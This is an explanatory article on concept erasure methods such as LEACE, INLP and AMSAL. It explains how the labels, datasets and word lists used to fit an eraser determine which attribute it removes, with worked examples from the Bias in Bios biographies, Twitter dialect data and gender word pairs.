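# How labeled data defines the concept that concept erasure removes

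## What is concept erasure, and what does it learn from labels?

Concept erasure is a family of machine learning methods that edit a model's internal representations so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. A representation, also called an embedding or activation, is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes 768 numbers for each word, and any later layer or separate classifier works only with those numbers. Information about gender is usually spread across many of them, so deleting one or two does not remove it.

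Much of the research on erasure uses the same collection of short biographies. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 of them from the web, covering 28 occupations, and labeled each with an occupation and a binary gender based on its pronouns. One biography describes Nancy Lee, a registered nurse with experience in weight loss surgery and diabetes. The task is to predict "nurse" from everything after the first sentence, as an automated recruiting system might. The classifiers they trained tended to do better for whichever gender already held the majority in an occupation. Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" helped only partly. For one type of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the classifier's advantage for women fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Other words in a biography are evidently associated with gender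 too, and nobody can list them all, which is a reason to intervene on the representation instead of the text.

### Probes and the uses of erasure

To find out whether representations contain information about gender, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the representation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and turns the sum into a prediction. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this does not show that the model uses it. The probe may even succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

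Erasure can test whether a model uses a piece of information, by removing it and seeing whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT. Linear probes could read a word's part of speech with 92% accuracy, and whether a phrase begins at that word with 85%. Erasing part of speech from the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Erasing phrase beginnings changed almost nothing. So although probes could find both properties, only part of speech mattered to the prediction at that layer.

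The other purpose given in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) is fairness. A classifier that predicts occupations from erased representations should have less information about gender. A third purpose is privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The same representations reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment and information the recipients should not have.

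Concept erasure starts with a dataset of representations, each with a label. The person doing the erasure uses this dataset to fit an eraser, which is a function that takes in a representation and returns an edited one.

### Linear guardedness

A classifier can no longer read an attribute from a set of representations when it does no better than always guessing the attribute's most common value. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls the representations linearly guarded for the attribute when this is true of every linear classifier. Belrose and colleagues use a more general definition. A representation X linearly guards a label Z if, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A constant predictor ignores the representation. If 40% of the biographies are about women, for example,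 it might give every biography a 40% chance of being about a woman.

Checking every predictor under every loss would be hopeless. Belrose and colleagues proved that the condition is equivalent to some much simpler ones:

- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Z.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output for each class, a property known in the fairness literature as statistical parity.

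If the biographies of women and the biographies of men have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant one. Because the predictor is linear, its average output over the women's biographies equals its output at their mean. Because the loss is convex, its average loss over those biographies is at least its loss at their mean (this is Jensen's inequality). The same holds for the men's biographies. When the two means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at both, so its average loss over all the biographies is at least that of a constant predictor with that output. The proof of the converse uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If the class means differ, starting from the best constant predictor and changing the weights slightly along the difference lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats every constant one.

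The second condition in the list concerns the cross-covariance matrix, Σ_XZ. It has a row for each coordinate of the representation and a column for each value of the label, and each entry measures how far the two vary together. When column j of the labels is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, the entry for coordinate i works out as

P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

that is, the frequency of the class times the distance of its mean from the overall mean. This is zero exactly when the two means agree, which ties the covariance condition to the one about means.

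For a binary label the matrix shrinks to a single column. Let p be the share of examples with Z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean representations of the two groups. The overall mean is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so μ₁ differs from it by (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). Multiplying by p gives

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

In the biographies, this is a vector pointing from the average representation of men to the average representation of women, and its length also depends on how evenly the biographies are split between the two. The representations are linearly guarded exactly when this vector is zero. The field still builds on this result. For example, *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, starts from it and treats erasure as controlling covariance.

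The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues used a nonlinear classifier to recover gender with over 99% accuracy from linearly erased representations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes most nonlinear erasers as giving limited guarantees of complete removal. The guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, as He and colleagues point out, the class means will differ slightly from the estimates, so some linear information about the concept may remain.

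### The LEACE formula

Which edits achieve guardedness? Belrose and colleagues showed that an edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b does so if and only if A sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero. That leaves far too much choice. Replacing every representation with zeros would qualify, and would destroy everything else as well. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of this form that moves the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

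r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here x is the representation to edit and E[X] is the mean representation in the fitting data. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X (a pseudoinverse if some direction has no variance). W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and reverses the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, which is the space of whitened directions that covary with the label.

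Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean and whitens the result, which means stretching and squeezing the data until its spread is equal in every direction and its coordinates no longer correlate. It then projects the whitened vector onto the directions linked to the label. Last, it unwhitens that projection, converting it back to the original scale, and subtracts it from x.

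Belrose and colleagues use a small example to show the purpose of the whitening. The example has four data points with two coordinates each. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the second is the sum of the first and the label.

| Representation | Label | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
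| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero guards the label, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE guards the label with a mean squared change of 1 by replacing the second coordinate with the best guess of it from the first, which keeps the part that doesn't depend on the label.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the biographies and reduced linear prediction of gender to chance by removing a single direction. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the occupation classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. Making gender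 linearly unpredictable across the whole dataset therefore does not make a classifier equally accurate for men and women within each occupation.

### Where the labels enter

In the formula, only P depends on the labels Z, while E[X] and W come from the representations alone. The labels affect P only through the space that the columns of the cross-covariance matrix span. Nothing else about the labels, including their names and how carefully someone assigned them, affects the result. For the biographies, LEACE therefore reduces several hundred thousand gender labels to one vector in 768 dimensions, and uses only the line along which the vector lies.

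Two labelings of the same data therefore give the same eraser whenever their cross-covariances span the same space. Swapping 0 and 1, for example, flips the sign of the cross-covariance but leaves the eraser unchanged. In the four-point example, the label could stand for gender or for handedness, and the edited points would be identical. If an annotator flips each gender label with probability 0.1, regardless of the text, the expected cross-covariance shrinks to 0.8 of its former size but keeps its direction, so with enough data the eraser comes out the same. Conversely, two columns both headed "gender" will produce different erasers if the differences between their group means lie along different lines.

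This dependence extends beyond LEACE. Any eraser of the form Ax + b must meet the same condition on A to achieve linear guardedness, so it must remove the space spanned by the cross-covariance. The methods differ in what else they remove or change.

An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds the directions to remove by training linear classifiers to predict the label. Ravfogel and colleagues train one classifier, then project every representation onto its nullspace, the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero, so that classifier can no longer predict the label. They repeat this on what remains until no new classifier does better than guessing the majority label. For BERT's representations of the biographies, they used 300 classifiers. Because the labels act through a series of trained classifiers, the result also depends on the training procedure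 and the stopping rule. INLP tends to remove more than necessary.

INLP can remove many more dimensions than LEACE. To erase part of speech with 18 tags, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 dimensions but left some of the information readable. LEACE removed 17, the most that the cross-covariance of 18 classes can span. For gender in word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference between the class means guards about as well as INLP's many rounds. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept has. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where a reversible change of coordinates raises the count from one to two, even though it loses no information.

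### The intended concept and the labeled concept

Every theorem above is about the labeled concept, which is Z, the column of labels. But the person doing the erasure usually cares about the intended concept, which is the attribute those labels are supposed to record. Measurement theory has long distinguished in the same way between an unobservable construct and its operationalization, the observable quantity that someone uses in its place. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a company that measures employee quality by past salary, and so builds existing pay disparities into its idea of quality.

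A probe trained on the same labels cannot reveal a mismatch between the labels and the intended concept, because LEACE by construction reduces such a probe to chance on the fitting data, whatever the labels mean. High accuracy before erasure is also weak evidence that the labels match the concept. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained 70 probes to tell surgeons from nurses on biographies in which occupation and gender mostly went together. For one language model, 65 of them were statistically as accurate as the best. When Klein changed only the gender of the person in the text, the occupation scores of those 65 probes moved by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse. When the training data no longer linked occupation to gender, the net shift nearly disappeared.

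Klein's result is a case of correlates, probably the most troublesome way for the two concepts to differ. The arrow μ₁ − μ₀ includes every average difference between the groups, whatever the cause. If the women in the data are more often nurses than the men are, the arrow from the average man to the average woman points partly toward nursing. Elazar and colleagues similarly saw signs that erasing grammatical relations between words removed other useful information. When they gave the correct relations back to BERT as extra input and retrained its final layer, word prediction recovered to only 74%, compared with 94% originally.

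The labels may also measure the wrong thing. Random labeling errors only shrink the difference between the means, as above, but systematic errors change its direction. If an annotator marked every biography without pronouns as male, the difference between the means would partly reflect whether a text contains pronouns, and the eraser would remove some of that information too.

The number of values a label can take also limits what erasure removes. A binary label yields at most one direction, so any variation in gender that does not separate the two group means remains. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that their binary coding leaves out people who do not fit it, and an eraser fitted to that coding has the same omission.

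Finally, the dataset may be too narrow. The class means here are averages over third-person English biographies from the web. One limitation of INLP that Ravfogel and colleagues list is that it assumes the training data are plentiful and come from the same distribution as the data it is later applied to. LEACE has the same limitation. It needs labels only for fitting, so a user can run the fitted eraser on job applications or clinical notes with no recorded gender, but it will still remove the direction that separated men from women in the biographies.

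## Where do the labels come from, and what do they measure?

Researchers in concept erasure usually compute labels from something easier to observe than the attribute itself, such as the pronouns in a text or the neighborhood where someone sent a tweet. Few labels come from asking people about the attribute. The eraser removes whatever separates the groups that the labels define.

### How researchers produce the labels

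To build the biographies dataset, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that start with two capitalized words followed by "is a" and an occupation. The occupation label comes from that opening. The gender label records which pronoun the biography's writer used, "he" or "she".

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as "(likely) self-identified" gender, because people typically write such biographies themselves or leave it to someone who knows them. They add that they cannot be sure who wrote the ones they collected. If a stranger wrote one, the label records how that stranger saw the person. Later work can omit this caveat. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023), for example, describes the texts as self-provided biographies paired with their authors' gender. Unless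 someone deletes the pronouns first, the model also reads them, so some of the difference between the average representations of women and men is just the difference between texts with "she" and texts with "he".

The second standard dataset consists of tweets, and erasure papers often call its target "race", as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does. In 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* still used both the tweets and the biographies as test data. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, collected the tweets to study African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. They had no record of any author's race, and inferred their labels as follows:

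1. They took 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States had sent in 2013 with a location attached. For each tweet they looked up the Census blockgroup, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and noted what percentage of the residents were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets.
2. They fitted a statistical model with a separate vocabulary for each of the four groups. The model assumes that a user's mix of vocabularies resembles the mix of residents in the user's neighborhood, but the mix can shift if the user's words point elsewhere.
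3. They kept the users whose language was at least 80% African-American by the model's estimate, and less than 5% Hispanic and Asian combined. This gave 830,000 tweets. The same procedure gave 7.3 million tweets from a white-aligned group.

The label therefore records whether someone tweets in words that are common in neighborhoods with many Black residents. A Black user who writes standard English may end up in the white-aligned group or be left out of the data. Blodgett and colleagues call the neighborhood percentages "a rough proxy" and point out that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all of its speakers are African-American. The names of the four vocabularies weren't always reliable either. The "Asian" one contained many Spanish and other foreign words, and its share of a user's language had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Asian share of the neighborhood, compared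 with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three groups.

Other labels follow a simple rule. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) defines a "negation" concept for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The label is 1 if the hypothesis contains a word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and −1 otherwise. A program can apply this rule without error, but a sentence can be a negation without any of those four words, as in "the man isn't asleep", or contain one without denying anything, as in "no doubt she won".

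Part-of-speech labels for large amounts of text usually come from a tagger, a program that predicts the tag of each word. Belrose and colleagues used one for text that had no tags. Taggers make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than on others. When Blodgett and colleagues needed tags for their tweets, they chose a tagger that earlier research had found, unlike other taggers, to be about equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets.

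Expert annotation is probably the closest thing to direct measurement. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues use for their privacy study, experts outlined every collapsed lung, acute rib fracture and chest tube. *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports* (Feng, Azzollini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's curators excluded 80 images because they lacked a clear label for a collapsed lung, which the curators attributed to human error. Several widely used public collections take their labels from radiologists' written reports instead, so a tube that the report does not mention may go unrecorded. But even a perfect outline records only a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so a patient whose tube came out the day before has the same history of treatment without the label.

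### Construct validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe in general terms the gap between a construct and its measurement. Here, the construct is the intended concept and the measurement is the column of labels. A set of assumptions, which they call a measurement model, links the two. Even measuring height requires assumptions about whether shoes count and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair.

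A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher whose score from a model based on students' tests rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in one year, an implausibly large change in teaching. Most labels in erasure research easily meet this standard of reliability, because a program that labels text by its pronouns always gives the same text the same label.

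Construct validity is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct. For Jacobs and Wallach it is always a matter of degree, and they distinguish seven aspects of it:

- face validity: the measurements look plausible;
- content validity: they cover the whole construct and only the construct;
- convergent validity: they agree with other, established measurements of it;
- discriminant validity: they do not pick up other constructs by accident;
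- predictive validity: they predict related facts that played no part in the measurement;
- hypothesis validity: they support hypotheses of interest about the construct;
- consequential validity: the effects of using them are acceptable.

The Twitter label measures dialect well. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to African-American pronunciation, and 30 of them were at least as likely in the African-American vocabulary as in the others. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", occurred about 12 times as often in the African-American group's tweets as in the white-aligned group's. This evidence doesn't show that the label measures race well. The label leaves out Black people who don't write in this dialect, which is a failure of content validity, and nobody can check its convergent validity because the dataset has no self-reported race. A paper that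 erases this label and reports that it erased race is treating dialect as race, which Blodgett and colleagues did not do.

Agreement between two measurements can also mislead, because both may have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts new arrests as if they were new crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of any other system built on arrests, so the correlation would not reveal the flaw. The biographies can have a similar problem. Shao, Ziser and Cohen assigned genders by matching each text against lists of gendered words, and their results agreed with the dataset's labels in over 96% of cases. Those labels also come from gendered words, so the agreement mainly shows that two word-counting procedures match.

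### Errors that leave the eraser unchanged

Some labels are wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same theory to language models that judge text, and distinguishes random from systematic measurement errors. A short derivation shows why random errors leave a linear eraser unchanged.

Let Z be the true label, 0 or 1, and let Z̃ be the recorded one. Suppose that a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability a, that a true 1 becomes a 0 with probability b, and that these probabilities do not depend on the representation X once the true label is given. The expected recorded label is then a for a true 0 and 1 − b for a true 1, or in one line

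E[Z̃ | X, Z] = a + (1 − a − b)Z.

Only this expectation matters for the covariance with X, and the constant a drops out:

Cov(X, Z̃) = (1 − a − b) Cov(X, Z).

If 20% of the labels flip each way, the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. For example, when the groups are equally large, the people labeled as women are 80% women and 20% men, and the people labeled as men are the reverse, so the two average representations are 60% as far apart as the true averages. They still differ along the same line, so with enough data LEACE produces the same eraser and makes the true label linearly unpredictable too. This fails when a + b = 1, because the recorded label is then independent of the true one and the covariance is zero.

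Flipped labels weaken the signal. With two equally large groups, flipping 20% of the labels in each shrinks the signal to 60% of its original size but leaves the sampling error in the covariance about the same. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so getting back to the original precision takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many. If 45% of the labels in each group are flipped, only a tenth of the signal is left, and the same precision takes 100 times as many examples.

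Labels with more than two values, such as part-of-speech tags, behave similarly. A confusion matrix replaces the factor 1 − a − b, and its entries give the probability that each true tag is recorded as each possible tag. LEACE still removes the same space if that matrix is invertible. If a tagger assigns every tag with the same probability to two parts of speech, the matrix is not invertible, and LEACE may not remove the directions that separate those two.

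### Errors that tilt it

The argument fails when mistakes are more common for some representations than for others. In general,

Cov(X, Z̃) = Cov(X, Z) + Cov(X, Z̃ − Z).

The difference Z̃ − Z is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative. When the chance of an error depends only on the true label, the second term is parallel to the first and only shortens it. Otherwise, the second term usually points in a different direction. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of errors that depend on the group. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more.

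Labels based on names are likely to have this problem. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned gender labels to users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by matching their display names against the names of babies born in England and Wales since 1996. They warn that such attributes are proxies. This method will probably do worse on names from other countries.

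In a made-up example, half of the users are women, and 40% of both women and men have foreign names. The lookup labels half of the women with foreign names as men and everyone else correctly, so 10% of all labels are wrong. Each representation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the second is 1 for foreign names and 0 for other names.

| | Gender coordinate | Name coordinate |
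|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the true label | 0.25 | 0 |
| Covariance with the error | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Covariance with the recorded label | 0.20 | −0.06 |

The direction to erase has tilted by about 17 degrees toward the direction for name origin. LEACE removes this tilted direction, which removes a little information about name origin and leaves some about gender. The remaining representation has a correlation of 0.29 with true gender and zero with the recorded label, so a probe trained on the recorded labels would not detect the remaining gender information. In the earlier case, twice as many labels were wrong, but the direction did not change. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how far an eraser can be trusted.

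If the intended concept is race, the Twitter label belongs in this category. Blodgett and colleagues' model assigned it partly from the tweets, and the representations come from the same tweets. People whose writing is atypical of their group are most likely to be mislabeled. The errors therefore correlate with dialect, and the erased direction tilts toward dialect.

### Erasure without a label for each example

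Sometimes researchers know only how common an attribute is overall, for example that half of the authors are women. Shao, Ziser and Cohen developed AMSAL (Assignment-Maximization Spectral Attribute removaL) for this situation. It builds on SAL, an eraser that removes the directions in which the representations and the labels covary most. AMSAL starts by assigning labels at random and then alternates between two steps:

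1. In the maximization step, it treats the current assignment as correct, computes the cross-covariance and finds the directions of highest covariance.
2. In the assignment step, it reassigns the labels to fit those directions as well as possible, while keeping each group within 20% to 30% of its known size.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen ran this for up to 100 rounds from three random starts, kept the assignment with the highest covariance, and erased the directions it gave. They justify this choice with a proof that the correct assignment very probably yields a higher covariance than a random shuffle. The proof does not rule out that another meaningful grouping could yield an even higher covariance.

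The table compares AMSAL with SAL fitted on the true labels. The gap is the typical difference between groups in how often a classifier correctly recognizes members of a class, such as an occupation. FastText is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

| Data | Labels assigned correctly | Task accuracy: before, AMSAL, true labels | Gap: before, AMSAL, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 85% | 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.18 |
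| Biographies, FastText | about 55% | 0.77, 0.74, 0.76 | 0.20, 0.17, 0.12 |
| Twitter dialect | 55–59% | 0.77, 0.52, 0.76 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.11 |

For BERT's representations of the biographies, SAL gave the same result with the assigned labels as with the true ones, though it did not reduce the gap much with either. Gender separates these representations so clearly that k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, recovered every label. INLP with the assigned labels cut the gap to 0.09 but lowered accuracy to 0.67, about the same as with the true labels. For FastText's representations, the assignments were little better than chance, and the true labels worked clearly better.

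AMSAL also did fairly well on a set of tweets by people who had stated their age and gender in a survey. The gender gap in the error of sentiment predictions fell from 0.011 to 0.002 and the age gap from 0.031 to 0.026, while the average error rose only from 0.745 to 0.754. Results were mixed on a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, where a score of 50% means no preference for stereotypes. BERT's gender score improved from 57% to 54%, but the religion score of RoBERTa, a related model, worsened from 61% to 73%. With the true labels it still worsened to 71%, so wrong assignments can't be the main reason for the decline.

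AMSAL failed outright on the dialect tweets. The task was to predict whether a tweet is positive or negative, and both sentiment and dialect split the data in half. The assigned labels matched the dialect label in only 55% to 59% of cases, but they matched sentiment in 74% to 76%. AMSAL had found sentiment instead of dialect, and erasing it reduced sentiment prediction to guesswork. The input could not have prevented this, because its only description of the target was "two groups of equal size", which fits sentiment as well as dialect, and sentiment was the easier split to find. Using the true labels of 20% of the examples to choose among the candidate assignments did not help much, as accuracy was still only 0.57 and the gap rose to 0.29.

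Shao, Ziser and Cohen then changed the sentiment split to 80–20, so that the algorithm could distinguish the two concepts by their proportions alone. They report that it now identified race quite consistently, but performance on the task still fell sharply. The F1 score, which unlike plain accuracy does not reward always guessing the majority, dropped from 0.66 to 0.49, while a classifier that gives every tweet the same label would get 0.44. They recommend comparing the assigned labels with the task labels before erasing anything. This quick check would have caught the failure on the balanced data.

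### Profile text in place of labels

Shao, Zhao and colleagues handle missing labels with a method called H-SAL, which replaces the label with an embedding of what users write about themselves in their profiles. H-SAL computes the cross-covariance between representations of users' answers and their profile embeddings, and removes the 50 strongest directions. The task is to predict whether other users found an answer helpful. The researchers use labels for gender, country and other attributes only to evaluate the result and to fit ordinary SAL for comparison.

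Averaged over three language models, H-SAL often did better than SAL did with explicit labels. On Stack Overflow, H-SAL cut the gap between countries from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points, while SAL cut it to 3.4. On the English-language site, SAL was clearly better for engagement, a measure of how active a user is, leaving a gap of 3.6 points compared with 6.5 for H-SAL. SAL removed far fewer directions, so the comparison isn't quite even. But removing 50 random directions barely changed the gaps, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the gains.

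It is less clear which concept H-SAL erases. It removes the same 50 directions for every attribute, and these contain whatever a profile and an answer have in common. Profiles mention job titles and qualifications, which may well be related to the quality of an answer. That would fit H-SAL's larger loss of accuracy. In the country comparison on Stack Overflow, accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with H-SAL and by 0.6 with SAL.

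The method also assumes that if profiles correlate with both the answers and the attribute, then removing what profiles share with answers will remove the attribute. Shao, Zhao and colleagues work out how far this holds. In the simplest case, where both correlations involve the same direction in the profile embeddings, let r be the correlation between answers and profiles and s the correlation between profiles and the attribute. The correlation between answers and the attribute is then at least

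rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)),

or zero if this is negative. Two correlations of 0.9 guarantee at least 0.62. Two correlations of 0.7 guarantee nothing, because the part of the profile that matches the answers may have no connection with the attribute.

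## How do word lists and names define a concept?

A researcher can also define a concept by listing words that stand for it, without labeling any texts. This approach comes from work on word embeddings, models from the 2010s that give each word one fixed vector. Each word is a data point, so ten words for women and ten for men make a small labeled dataset. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes from a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles, in which "receptionist" was closer to "she" and "architect" was closer to "he".

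### Ten word pairs for gender

Their method has four steps:

1. List pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender. They used three pairs of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two pairs of relatives (mother–father and daughter–son), one pair of first names (Mary–John), and four general pairs (female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy).
2. In each pair, subtract the vector of the male word from that of the female word, and scale the difference to length 1.
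3. Find the leading principal component of the ten differences d₁, …, d₁₀. This is the unit vector g for which the sum of the squares (dᵢ · g)² is largest, so it is the single direction that fits all ten best.
4. From every word that ought to be neutral, remove the part that lies along g, which turns w into w − (w · g)g, and scale the result back to length 1.

A single pair of words, such as "man" and "woman", would define gender poorly. "Man" is also an exclamation ("oh man!"), a verb ("man the station") and a word for people in general, and "woman" has none of these uses. The difference between the two vectors therefore mixes gender with the other senses of "man". "Grandfather" has a similar problem because it is also a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation". Each pair also has its own associations, and word counts from any finite collection of text are noisy. Combining ten pairs should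 reduce the effect of anything peculiar to one pair.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that g explains most of the variance in the ten differences, whereas ten random directions would each explain roughly a tenth. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, computed the cosines between the same ten differences and got a mean of 0.5, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. The sum of ten unit vectors with that mean cosine has a squared length of 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, so the leading component explains at least 55/10 = 5.5 of the 10 units of variance, or 55%. The remaining variance, up to 45%, comes from what the pairs do not share.

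To check whether the pairs match what people mean by gender, the researchers asked crowd workers in the United States for two lists of words, one gendered by definition (such as "waitress") and one gendered by stereotype (such as "sewing" and "football"). They kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list. They then used each pair to classify the words. With she–he, for example, a word counts as female if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he". For most pairs, the results matched the crowd's labels on 80% to 90% of the words. She–he matched 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones, while Mary–John matched 75% and 87%.

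The method also needs a second list, of words to leave alone, since "queen" should stay female. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "brother" and picked 218 gender-specific words from the results by hand. They then used these to train a classifier, which extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They call the choice of words subjective and give borderline cases such as "beard", because some women have beards, and "nursing", which is a profession open to anyone but also means breastfeeding. The eraser's effect on a word like "rabbi" depends on whether the word is on the list.

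After the edit, crowd workers judged 6% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. But analogies are weak evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar that the answer to "man is to X as woman is to what?" tends to be any word close to X, such as "apples" for "apple".

### How far the direction depends on the list

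A mean cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If someone defined gender by she–he alone and erased that direction, a difference at 60 degrees to it, possibly woman–man, would keep 75% of its squared length. So two reasonable definitions of gender can lead to quite different erasers.

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each of the ten word pairs and took the sign of the score as the word's gender. For the simplest score, agreement among the pairs had a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same gender with all ten pairs. On one of the scores, "surgeon" was male with the she–he pair and female with the woman–man pair.

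Changes that should not matter had similar effects. With she–he as the pair, "surgeon" was male but "surgeons" was female. Agreement between singular and plural professions averaged 0.46 over the ten pairs. Agreement between lowercase and capitalized pairs, such as she–he and She–He, averaged 0.42, and for gal–guy and Gal–Guy it was 0.03, practically chance.

Some of these flips involve words close to the dividing line, where a small change is enough. But closeness can't explain all of them, because switching from one pair to another moved a profession's score by more than a standard deviation in 69% of cases. Zhang and colleagues tested one pair at a time, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues combined all ten to find the direction to remove, so the results are weaker evidence about that combined direction.

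Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, tested the combined direction. They repeatedly resampled the gender words and the neutral words and recomputed how strongly the neutral words align with gender. The results varied so much that many differences between collections of text were not statistically significant, such as the politics forum on Reddit appearing more biased than the pictures forum. The programming forum still came out as more biased than the politics forum. The number of dimensions in the embedding affected the results even more than the words did, because cosines shrink as dimensions are added.

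A gender pair's peculiarities probably come mostly from how people use its two words in the text, rather than from chance in training the embeddings. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings for each combination of text collection and algorithm, changing only the random seed, and scored words with 23 gender pairs. Most words and most pairs gave acceptably consistent scores from one training run to the next, though rare words were more often unstable. The three common scoring formulas agreed much less well with one another.

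### Word lists in published research

For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from the texts under study, six borrowed lists from psychology or other social sciences, and five used lists that the researchers chose by hand. Some papers used more than one of these methods. The papers often didn't explain their choices, and for one paper Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

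Several lists include words for the concept they are supposed to be independent of. One for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with domestic work would partly compare women with women. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds a stereotype into the definition. Lists of typically Black and typically white surnames, drawn from US census data, both contain "Harris" and "Robinson", and the direction computed from the two lists barely separates them.

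The same list can also pick out different things in different texts. Antoniak and Mimno applied the ten pairs of 2016 to an embedding of 8,888 *New York Times* articles from April to June of that year. The words at the female end of the resulting direction were "herself", "Ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant". The male end had "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "Syndergaard", the name of a New York Mets pitcher. Although baseball was not on the list, erasing this direction would remove some information about it along with gender.

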